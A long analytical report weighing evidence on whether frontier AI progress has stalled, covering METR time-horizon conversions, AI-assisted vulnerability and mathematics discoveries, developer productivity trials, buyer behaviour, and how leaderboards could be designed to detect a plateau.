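Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours for the frontier as a whole on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He concludes that the popular charts mislead people about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

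A simple version of such a conversion uses Epoch's observation that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon:

horizon = h₀ × 2^((C − C₀)/5)

The starting point is GPT-5, which has a score C₀ of 150 and a 50% horizon h₀ of 3.6 hours on METR's January tasks. GPT-6 Astra's original score of 166 is 16 points higher, equivalent to 3.2 doublings of the horizon, which gives a 50% horizon of about 33 hours. An 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter, or 5.5 to 8 hours here. That agrees well with the six or seven hours behind Naam's first comparison.

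### Three objections

Naam answers three objections. One is that ECI may be a poor guide to hours, and it is certainly imprecise. If the horizon doubles every four ECI points instead of every five, Astra's 50% horizon rises from 33 hours to 57, and if it doubles every six, it falls to 23. Epoch's later three-point revision of Astra's score would alone raise the estimate by half. The hours used to calibrate any conversion are also very uncertain for long horizons, as Cotra noted of Claude Opus 4.6.

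This objection applies most strongly to the ratios of 133 and 177. Claude Fable 5 was the highest-scoring public model on 1 September. The simple conversion gives it an 80% horizon of 3.4 to 5 hours, and Naam's 26.7 hours is at least five times that. The smaller ratios are better supported because we can check them without ECI. Faisal reported that METR's November tests put Astra's horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

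Another objection is that some tasks researchers delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask for a fix to something that isn't broken, or the agent may lack access to the files it needs. If a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed on exactly 80%, and any agent that made a single mistake would have no 80% horizon.

But impossible tasks could explain the whole gap only if they were common and became more common as tasks got longer. To have an 80% horizon of six or seven hours, agents would need to complete about 80% of the possible tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. They completed 35% of all tasks in that group, so more than half would have to be impossible. If the same share of two-to-four-hour tasks were impossible, agents could not have completed 46% of those, as they did.

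The last objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. It has not published comparable success rates, and Naam criticises it for this. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under supervision. The measure relies partly on ratings by Claude, and it reflects how much work staff hand over as well as how well Claude does it. A lead for Anthropic would not change the ratio of 33, because that ratio compares OpenAI's models with benchmark estimates for those same models.

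Another reason for the gap is the definition of an hour. METR's hours are based on people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff on METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a 12-minute task at OpenAI could be a task of one to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and the ratio of 33 would shrink to between 2 and 7. The familiarity assumed in the OpenAI classifier's estimates could therefore matter more than any of the three objections.

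### A lower level, and perhaps slower growth

A difference in units cannot explain why the gap is widening, because it would affect every month equally. To see how fast OpenAI's horizon has grown, one can fit METR's curve to the success rates for March and October, and treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (their geometric midpoints):

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
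| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure for 80% success is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has hardly grown since March. But the data begin at two-hour tasks, and the figure depends on extending the curve far below that. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put it anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes in October and from 9 to 17 in March. The curve also became flatter, because the odds of success rose more on long tasks than on shorter ones, and this holds down the 80% horizon.

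The 50% horizon is closer to the data. Its growth is equivalent to doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest tests and every seven months in its original trend. At METR's latest pace, the horizon would have grown 3.8-fold since March. Naam is therefore probably right that the gap is widening, but at 50% success it widened by a factor of about 1.5 in seven months, about half as much as at 80%.

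OpenAI's records therefore support a lower level of ability than METR's chart suggests and, less firmly, slower growth. They do not support a plateau. If agents had stopped improving in March, changes in what researchers delegated would have to explain a threefold rise in the odds on both groups of tasks. That is arithmetically possible, but over the same months OpenAI's models also improved on the fixed tests in Epoch's index, where researchers' choices could not affect the mix of tasks.

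### Discoveries as a public record

Companies' internal data are hard to check, but anyone can count published discoveries. If AI is becoming more useful for research, discoveries should be coming faster, whether AI makes them alone or helps people make them. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR note with data up to August 2026, looks for changes of slope in many such counts, with January 2026 as the likely turning point. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR's researchers warn that some mistakes probably remain.

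The sharpest change is in reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. The yearly rates below assume that reports continue at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Marked as found with AI or by an AI firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | at least 18 |
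| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the share of reports rated "low" in severity fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36, so the extra reports were not all trivial. Attackers have not yet exploited many more flaws than before. The security firm Vulncheck counted 10% more exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while reports of new vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so this comparison may change.

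Even so, a surge in reports is weak evidence that models are still improving. Anthropic announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If models had stopped improving that month, spending on this scale would still have produced many new reports. Because well-tested software contains a limited number of flaws, the number of reports may also eventually fall, no matter how good models become.

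In mathematics the evidence of faster discovery is harder to read. The number of combinatorics papers posted to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743 a month, but a paper is not always a discovery. Lists of problems that mathematicians drew up years ago make a stricter test. By METR's count, AI had helped to settle three entries on such lists in 2026:

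- Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century.
- Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled Problem 44 on Ben Green's list of 100.
- OpenAI's Astra answered half of Green's Problem 100.

Mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year from Green's list. In 2026 they solved three, including one solution that METR does not attribute to AI. If solutions arrive at random at the old rate, three or more should occur in more than one year in four, so the count alone is weak evidence that the rate has risen. It is more informative that a model contributed to the other two solutions.

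METR found no clear change of slope in seven series of records for algorithms. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. AI has made five contributions to a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but they account for little of the overall progress. In a similar contest for an image classifier, an AI system set the newest acknowledged record, cutting the time by about 23%. Earlier records had brought gains of similar size.

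Some of the seven series could hardly have shown an acceleration. The series for Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, ends with the 2025 release, before METR's turning point. Nobody has improved the record for the Hutter Prize, a text-compression contest, since October 2023, and its rules forbid the graphics chips that language models usually run on. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has limited how much Claude Fable 5 will help the public with frontier AI development. The lack of acceleration in these records is puzzling if one expects AI to speed up all technical work, but it cannot settle whether models are improving.

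### After the proofs of autumn 2026

One of METR's seven series changed abruptly within months. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how fast the work needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010, all made by people, had lowered the best proven value by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That lowers the value by 0.12, about 50 times as much as the six earlier improvements combined. No method can do better than the exact value, so a chart of the series will be flat from now on.

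The METR note still counts six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, but elsewhere METR's researchers quote Anthropic's account of how Claude proved one of the six, the Riemann hypothesis. According to that account, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to make a serious attempt and left the mathematical choices to it.

These proofs avoid the main faults of fixed tests, since nobody had the answers for a model to memorise and there is no ceiling on the score. They are strong evidence that the best models were still improving at mathematics in autumn 2026, but weaker evidence about work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far such gains carry over to work like choosing a research direction.

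Proofs are also a poor measure of reliability, because a company announces the problems its model solved and outsiders seldom learn how many others it tried. The announced results can also contain errors. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

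## Users' reports, buyers' choices and controlled trials

Most people who say that models have stopped improving base this on their own work, where they tried a new model and found it about as useful as the old one. *On Recent AI Model Progress* (Valentine, 2025) is the best-known report of this kind. Valentine posted it on 24 March on the blog of his security start-up, ZeroPath. According to Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, it went viral on the discussion site LessWrong, where Valentine gave it the blunter title quoted at the start of this report.

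### A start-up that stopped noticing new models

Valentine and three friends began work in June 2024 on a tool that scans large codebases for security flaws. They hoped it would replace much of the work of penetration testers, who are paid to break into software to find its weaknesses. When they switched parts of the tool from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it immediately made fewer basic mistakes and described flaws better. They then tried nearly every major release. Claude 3.6 brought a minor gain and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. No other model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the company's internal test scores or to its developers' ability to find new bugs. Most of the other start-up founders Valentine spoke to had the same experience, although they worked in different industries.

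He considered three explanations. AI companies might be training on the test answers, which he guessed was part of the reason. Benchmarks might also be too much like school exams, with short, self-contained questions, whereas his tool had to find its way around a codebase too large for the model to read at once and work out what the software was meant to protect. Finally, companies might be training models to sound clever in conversation. Even when he told the models to report only flaws that affected live services, they flagged harmless code as dangerous. Someone chatting with a model can ignore a false alarm, but false alarms accumulate in a product that combines many answers.

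The post contains no scores, so readers can't judge how small the gains were. The company's internal tests had begun to saturate as soon as it adopted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one commenter asked whether this explained the small gains since. Saturation may explain the test scores, but not why the developers found no more bugs. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models needed different surrounding software to work well as agents. Someone else who worked on automated penetration testing had seen the same pattern as Valentine, but couldn't tell whether the cause was the models or prompts that nobody had yet adapted to them.

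Other replies under *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* disputed how widespread the problem was. GPT-4.5 scored 69% and GPT-4o 48% on private questions that the search company Kagi uses to test models, a gap that leaked answers can't easily explain. Another commenter pointed out that these questions were also short and self-contained. An employee of a market research firm reported that in about six months AI had gone from being a useful extra to being able to automate around half of the firm's work. A Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company works hard to keep test questions out of its training data but does try to raise its scores on prominent benchmarks. The employee added that benchmarks had mostly stopped predicting usefulness.

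When asked whether his line levelled off, Valentine said it did, below the level of a human professional. He also conceded that his first wording had exaggerated the trouble with newer models, and edited the post. He had not tried GPT-4.5 because it cost too much to deploy. The disappointing period had lasted about seven months, during which o1 set a record on Epoch's index. His report is good evidence that one demanding product gained little from those releases, but it covers too short a period and depends too heavily on one piece of software to establish a plateau in security work.

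### The same field a year later

A commenter on the post later asked whether Valentine's experience had changed since the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Someone, apparently Valentine, replied that it was "completely different" and that the vulnerabilities his company was finding with OpenAI's latest Codex models were "crazy".

ZeroPath's *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 pairs of functions (small units of code). One function in each pair had a known security flaw, and the other was the repaired version. The model got a pair right if it reported a flaw in the flawed function and none in the repaired one.

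| Model and instructions | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked only whether the code is vulnerable | 12.9% |
| Opus 4.6, asked to list flaws | 13.6% |
| Opus 4.6, with limited evidence for each flaw | 19.3% |
| Opus 4.6, with extensive evidence | 20.1% |
| Opus 4.6, with extensive evidence and a second agent to check it | 23.2% |

A company that used only the simplest instructions would have concluded that models had hardly improved since GPT-4. With the most elaborate instructions, the score nearly doubled. Some of that gain came from the instructions, since the GPT-4 figure is from a 2024 study that asked for a yes or no answer. Opus's task was also harder because it had to name the flaws, and Walker calls the comparison very rough.

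Opus found the known flaw in up to 28.5% of the pairs. It also reported flaws in 37% to 52% of the repaired functions, so Valentine's complaint about false alarms still applied. Results also varied between runs. With the checking agent, Opus got 175 pairs right in at least one of three runs, but only 49 in all three, so two developers who each tried it once on the same code could have formed opposite opinions.

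An outside test by the security firm Forescout shows faster progress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that 55% of the models tested in 2025 failed basic vulnerability research, and none of those tested in 2026 did. The share that could not write a working attack fell from 93% to about half. These shares depend on which models Forescout picked each year. The basic test also can't show further progress now that every tested model passes it.

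Valentine had chosen this work as a good test of whether models were improving outside narrow programming tasks. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this work may suit language models better than any other software problem, because it is full of known patterns and the model can check each attempt. If Ptacek is right, we can learn little from the recovery in Valentine's field about fields where checking is harder.

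### Why a better model can feel the same

By late 2026 the complaint had become more specific. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He still uses Opus for most things and finds it better for editing, but he recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Fable's gains over Opus on the published benchmarks are similarly split, minimal on some and large on others. He gives most weight to a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, the test made from freelance projects. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the default.

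The S-curve explains how both halves of that verdict can be true. In this invented example, a new model is better than the old one by one log-odds unit on every task:

| | Old model | New model | Attempts with each model to detect the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy request | 97% | 98.9% | about 440 |
| Hard request | 10% | 23% | about 60 |

The last column gives the number of attempts needed for a gap of that size to reach the usual significance threshold. Someone who makes five easy requests a day would need to use each model for almost three months, and keep a careful record, to notice that the error rate had dropped by nearly two thirds. Someone who brings hard problems sees the success rate more than double. For the first user, progress has in practice ended unless they start giving the models harder work. Hong's November tests at Epoch showed that there is still plenty of such work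 to give.

### What people pay for

Buyers' choices can seem like better evidence than opinions, because money is at stake. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's analysis from August, uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. About 84% of the tokens there came from models that scored more than 10% below the best available on the service. In one week of August, six models produced about 80% of the tokens. On average, these six reached about 77% of the top score on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $0.50 per million tokens, 2.5% of the $20 price of Claude Fable 5.

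The best models were still improving, with the top score on that index up by two thirds since the previous November. Over roughly the same period, the share of tokens going to models near the frontier fell slightly, from 17.5% to 14.6%. Once a cheap model sorts customer emails correctly, a business has no reason to pay for a better one. Cheap models are also improving. The best open-weight model averaged 47.5% of the frontier score in the first thirteen weeks of the data and 70.9% in the last thirteen, which ended in May. As cheap models improve, they can do more jobs, and this moves demand away from the frontier.

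Token counts also understate the share of spending that goes to expensive models. If 16% of tokens cost $20 per million and the rest cost $0.50, the expensive ones account for 88% of spending. Most frontier models are cheaper than Fable 5, so the true share is lower, but still far above 16%. Tunguz also cites the payments company Ramp, whose customers spent 11% of their Anthropic budget on Fable 5 a month after its launch, although it accounted for only 6% of the tokens. OpenRouter's data also exclude purchases made directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which probably leaves out many of the heaviest users of those companies' best models.

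Tunguz expects each new frontier model to win less of the market than the one before. That could make training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars unprofitable, which could eventually slow progress. But market share can't show whether progress has already slowed, because sales figures would look much the same if models were still improving but customers were satisfied with the ones they had.

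### How wrong an impression can be

Users' impressions have a more basic weakness, which METR exposed by accident in 2025 while trying to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the same models that ZeroPath was relying on.

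The developers predicted the effect beforehand and estimated it again afterwards. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also gives the forecasts of outside experts. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results amount to this:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
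| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 102 to 139. So the developers were slower with AI, but afterwards they still believed they had been faster. Their estimate was off by 39 minutes in 100. The difference between one model and its successor is often smaller than that, so an experienced user could easily miss a real improvement or see one that did not exist.

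People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, freelancers finished a standard task 56% faster but guessed that the gain was about 35%. A constant error would cancel out when people compared two models, but these two trials suggest that the error varies. The trials differ in too many ways to show what it depends on. A model's personality may affect it. *A Bear Case* argues that making a model more pleasant is enough to make it feel smarter, and that this explains most of the affection for one version of Claude Sonnet. Its evidence also consists of impressions, including the writer's own early enthusiasm for OpenAI's Deep Research, whose summaries the writer later found to be mostly "AI slop".

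Trials measure usefulness directly, but each one tests only the tools available at the time. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) lists three: the Copilot trial, a study of 4,867 developers at several large companies that found a 26% gain, and METR's trial, which found a 19% slowdown. The results get steadily worse in order of publication, mainly because the people and the work changed rather than because AI got worse. In the company study, the gains went mostly to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. METR had recruited only senior developers who knew their codebase.

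### Developers who would not work without AI

Measuring change over time requires repeating the same trial with newer models. METR came close with a second trial that began in August 2025, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The developers again chose the tasks, which were then randomly assigned. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

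| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group alone shows a clear speed-up. For judging a plateau, though, the change between the trials is what matters. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors. That would count as a real improvement in under a year, provided the ten who came back were typical of the original 16.

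METR does not trust the estimates. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and a drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR (2026) concludes that the trial probably understates the speed-up, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase since early 2025.

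This bias can create a false plateau, because the trial design misses more of AI's benefit as AI becomes more useful. Suppose that AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 80% on the other three, and that all ten would take equally long without it. The true saving is 31%. If developers keep the three tasks with the 80% saving out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. A year later, better models save 80% on five of the tasks and 10% on the rest, so the true saving is 45%. The developers now hold back the five tasks with the 80% saving, and the measured saving is 10% again.

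Even without the bias, small trials can reliably detect only large changes. If two trials were each as precise as METR's first, the time taken with AI would have to fall by about 20% between them for the change to be statistically significant. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 1,100 tasks in each trial. Many repeated trials might reveal a large slowdown in progress, but two would not be enough to distinguish a plateau from a few months of ordinary progress.

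### Asking, reading logs, and comparing two models

METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. By this measure, users reported rapid improvement and expected a somewhat smaller rise over the next year. But they gave all three numbers in the same survey, so they were recalling the first and guessing the last. The gain they remembered also falls in the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown, though the trial measured speed rather than value and studied different people.

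There are other reasons to discount the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR would like to ask the same people the same questions again, which would at least let it compare recorded answers instead of relying on people's memories.

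Logs of what agents do are more objective. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used the logs of seven METR technical staff to estimate that Claude Code cut the time they needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for in January. The staff used it where they expected it to help, and they might never have done some of those tasks by hand. The analysis therefore treats the factor as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, and the true gain as substantially lower.

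The newest method suits the question of a plateau better than any of these. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had AI to work with, and because the task was fixed, participants could not withhold tasks from the study.

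Both models faced the same task, so the pilot measures the rate of improvement without a repeat a year later. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and Fable 5 from June, so the improvement on this task took about four months. That is direct evidence that people were still getting more out of newer models on this kind of work in the first half of 2026. However, the pilot covers only one task, which a computer can score. There is also a limit to how much a script can be sped up, so the task will saturate if METR keeps giving it to newer models.

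## Leaderboard designs that would show a plateau

METR's pilot could measure the rate of improvement because both groups did the same task and only the model differed. Few leaderboards make such a clean comparison. To see how much their design matters, suppose the best model's ability, in the log-odds units used earlier, rises by one unit a year for three years. Its history could then go three ways. Ability could keep rising at that pace (steady), gain half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth (slowing), or stay where it is (stopped). All the numbers here are illustrative:

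| | Year 3, all histories | Year 6, steady | Year 6, slowing | Year 6, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Fixed test | 90.5% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Rating lead over a rival | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Linked index with fresh questions | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Repeated panel of real tasks | 12% | 73% | 25% | 12% |

The fixed test has 200 questions, and its answer key is wrong on 5% of them. In all three histories, the score rises from 47.5% to 90.5% in the first three years and then seems to level off. Even with steady progress, the score rises only 4.3 points after year 3, about 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The test therefore cannot reliably distinguish the three histories.

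The rating does too, because the rival improves at the same pace as the leader. It would distinguish the three histories better if the site kept the year-3 model in its battles. If a fifth of prompts separate old models from new ones, the year-6 model would lead the year-3 model by about 64 points in the steady history, 29 in the slowing one and none in the stopped one.

The panel uses the same 50 difficult jobs each time, and people grade the results. It makes steady progress obvious, but a rise from 12% to 25% is only about 1.7 standard errors, so the panel can't reliably distinguish slowing from stopping. The linked index can distinguish all three histories if its standard error is 0.2 units. Steady progress and slowing can still be hard to tell apart, because a unit at the top of the scale may not represent the same progress as one at the bottom. The index also measures only the kinds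 of work its questions cover.

### Fresh questions and fixed anchors

Fresh questions give models room to improve, and private ones are harder to memorise. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private tests to its index, gave held-out questions more weight "to prevent gaming", and dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. By November the index was at version 5.0.1, whose nine tests include 657 private office-automation tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Keeping tests private may not delay saturation, since Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests held up no better than public ones, although expert-written tests did hold up better. They recommend refreshing tests periodically and rotating hidden subsets.

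New questions are expensive to write, and they make new scores hard to compare with old ones. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. Running the same models on both versions links the old scores to the new ones, so the trend can still be followed.

Anchor tasks, which stay in every version and which every new model attempts, are a more permanent solution. If scores on the anchors hold still while the overall score drops, the new questions are harder. Linking each version to the next adds some error, though. If each yearly link has an independent standard error of 0.2 units, six links in a row have a combined standard error of 0.2 × √6, or about 0.5 units. Organisers can shorten the chain by running old models directly on new questions, but only while companies still offer the old models. The anchors also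 have to range from easy to very hard, or the best models will soon solve them all. The longer the anchors stay in use, the more likely they are to leak.

I know of no large leaderboard that does all this, but some now use an anchor model.

 On AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis fixes one setting of GPT-5.5 at 1,000 rating points and freezes each model's rating when it enters the index. Later arrivals therefore can't push an old score up or down, though an unlucky early rating stays wrong. The index converts the rating to a share of full marks:

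share = (rating − 500) / 2000, limited to between 0 and 1

The rating has a 15% weight in the index, and a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 index points. Above 2,500, a better rating adds nothing, so this scale has a ceiling too. Artificial Analysis says it may move the limits as models improve, which would break the trend again. Arena added "stable score anchoring" to its agent ranking on 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

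### Ties are for ranks, not trends

Error bars stop readers from treating noise as progress, and they cost almost nothing to print. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Here is an invented example:

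| Model | Rating | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,510 | 1,505–1,515 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,505 | 1,500–1,510 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,497 | 1,492–1,502 | 2–3 |

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and C are tied under that rule because both could be second, even though A's whole interval lies above C's. This caution is reasonable when a company wants to claim first place.

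Comparing each model only with its predecessor is a poor way to look for a plateau. Suppose a company releases five models, each three points better than the last and each with an interval of ±5. Each model is statistically tied with its predecessor, yet the fifth is 12 points ahead of the first, or 3.3 standard errors. Someone who looks only at the four ties will see a plateau and miss the progress that a line fitted through all five ratings would show. A leaderboard should therefore publish an interval for the trend as well as for each score.

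### What Arena changed, and what it did not

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al.) ends with five recommendations for Arena. The table compares them with Arena's policy in late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Not adopted for private variants, which companies can withdraw. Arena does publish the score of any public model once testing begins |
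| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open models, such as the bottom 30% of each | No such rule |
| Choose the pairs whose votes would reduce uncertainty most | Not adopted as proposed. Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

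LMArena first promised to mark pre-release scores as provisional only if a company tested more than ten models in parallel. The final rule drops that threshold, but it also drops the number of fresh votes required. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so unreleased models can appear in up to 80%.

The most important thing missing for measuring a trend is a register of the variants each company tests. Even a register without scores would help. If a company had tested ten versions, each with a standard error of 10 points, readers could subtract the 15 points that the best of ten equally good versions would be expected to gain by luck. They would subtract too much if the versions differed in quality, so publishing every score would be better. The drawback is that companies would reveal unfinished work and might test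 less. LMArena argues that early testing helps companies find their best model, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to allow it.

A register of tested variants would still omit models that companies never submit. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, calls its own leaderboard data a convenience sample for this reason. If companies submit only the releases they are proud of, a trend fitted to the submissions will leave out the failures.

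Retiring the bottom 30% of each group, as recommended, would be fairer to open models, but it could make a plateau harder to see. It would mostly remove old models, which are needed as fixed points for measuring a trend. Arena could instead keep a few models from each year in its battles for as long as anyone can run them.

### Scores at a stated cost

A company can often raise a score by letting its model spend more on each task. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) published these scores and costs:

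| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

Fable scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 but cost 83% more per task. A chart of the best score at any price would include that gain, while a chart of the best score for under $1 would not. Both charts are worth drawing. If only the any-price score rises, buyers are getting better results only by paying more. If only the under-$1 score rises, the best models have stopped improving but their abilities are getting cheaper. The Arena *Product Changelog* records that the agent ranking has measured task cost since August.

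Reliability needs the same treatment. If a model succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task, it will succeed five times out of five on only 33% of tasks. At 95%, it will do so on 77%. An improvement that looks modest in single attempts can therefore more than double the work a user can safely hand over. The main expense is the extra runs, since five attempts cost about five times as much as one.

### *The Capability Frontier* and its 82%

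Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, object to scoring one model on one run. Most of them work at Martian, a company that builds software for choosing between models. They ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks and compared the best single model with better ways of choosing an answer:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy | Average cut in errors | Average cost per question |
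|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one run | 82.4% | | $0.17 |
| The best model for each question, known in advance | 88.8% | 54% | $0.08 |
| One answer from every model, and a perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% | $0.93 |
| Ten answers from every model, and a perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% | $9.34 |

The 82% of model performance that the paper's subtitle says benchmarks miss is actually a reduction in errors. In the last row, a question counts as solved if any of 210 attempts is right, which assumes a free judge that always finds the right attempt. By the paper's own figures, achieving the 82% reduction costs 55 times as much as using the single model, although the abstract describes the comparison as being at matched cost.

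The 82% is also an average of the percentage cuts in errors on each test, so nearly solved tests count as much as hard ones. On a set of Python problems, accuracy rose 2.6 points, from 97.4% to 100%, which counts as a 100% cut in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, accuracy rose 33 points, which counts as a cut of only 56%. Calculated from the average accuracies instead, the overall cut is (95.2 − 82.4) / (100 − 82.4), or 73%. By the same method, the 54% becomes 36%.

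Guessing inflates some of the results further. Each GPQA Diamond question has four possible answers, so if 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.75²¹). The study reports a perfect score on this test when a perfect judge chooses from one answer per model, but that score is hardly evidence of knowledge.

The researchers chose the best model for each question by estimating every model's chance of success from ten runs. The model with the highest estimate is often just the luckiest, as with private variants on Arena, so they corrected for this bias by fitting a curve to how it shrinks with more runs and extrapolating from it. They say the simple version of the curve needs at least 50 runs, so they used a more flexible one and checked it on simulated data. The correction lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points but raised the estimated cost by about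 half.

Fowler and colleagues' case against single scores holds where there is an easy and reliable way to check answers. A programmer with good tests can ask several models for a fix and keep one that passes, so a single-run score understates what that programmer can achieve. Someone who asks for legal advice has no such check. The researchers acknowledge that real judges make mistakes and cost money, which would shrink the gains from choosing among several answers.

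The proposed frontier would be a poor test for a plateau, because it rises whenever anyone adds models. Suppose each of 21 models solves a question 1% of the time. With ten attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. Adding 21 equally weak models raises it to 99%, though no model has improved. The study also covers only one period, so it can't show whether ordinary scores have understated recent progress more than earlier progress.

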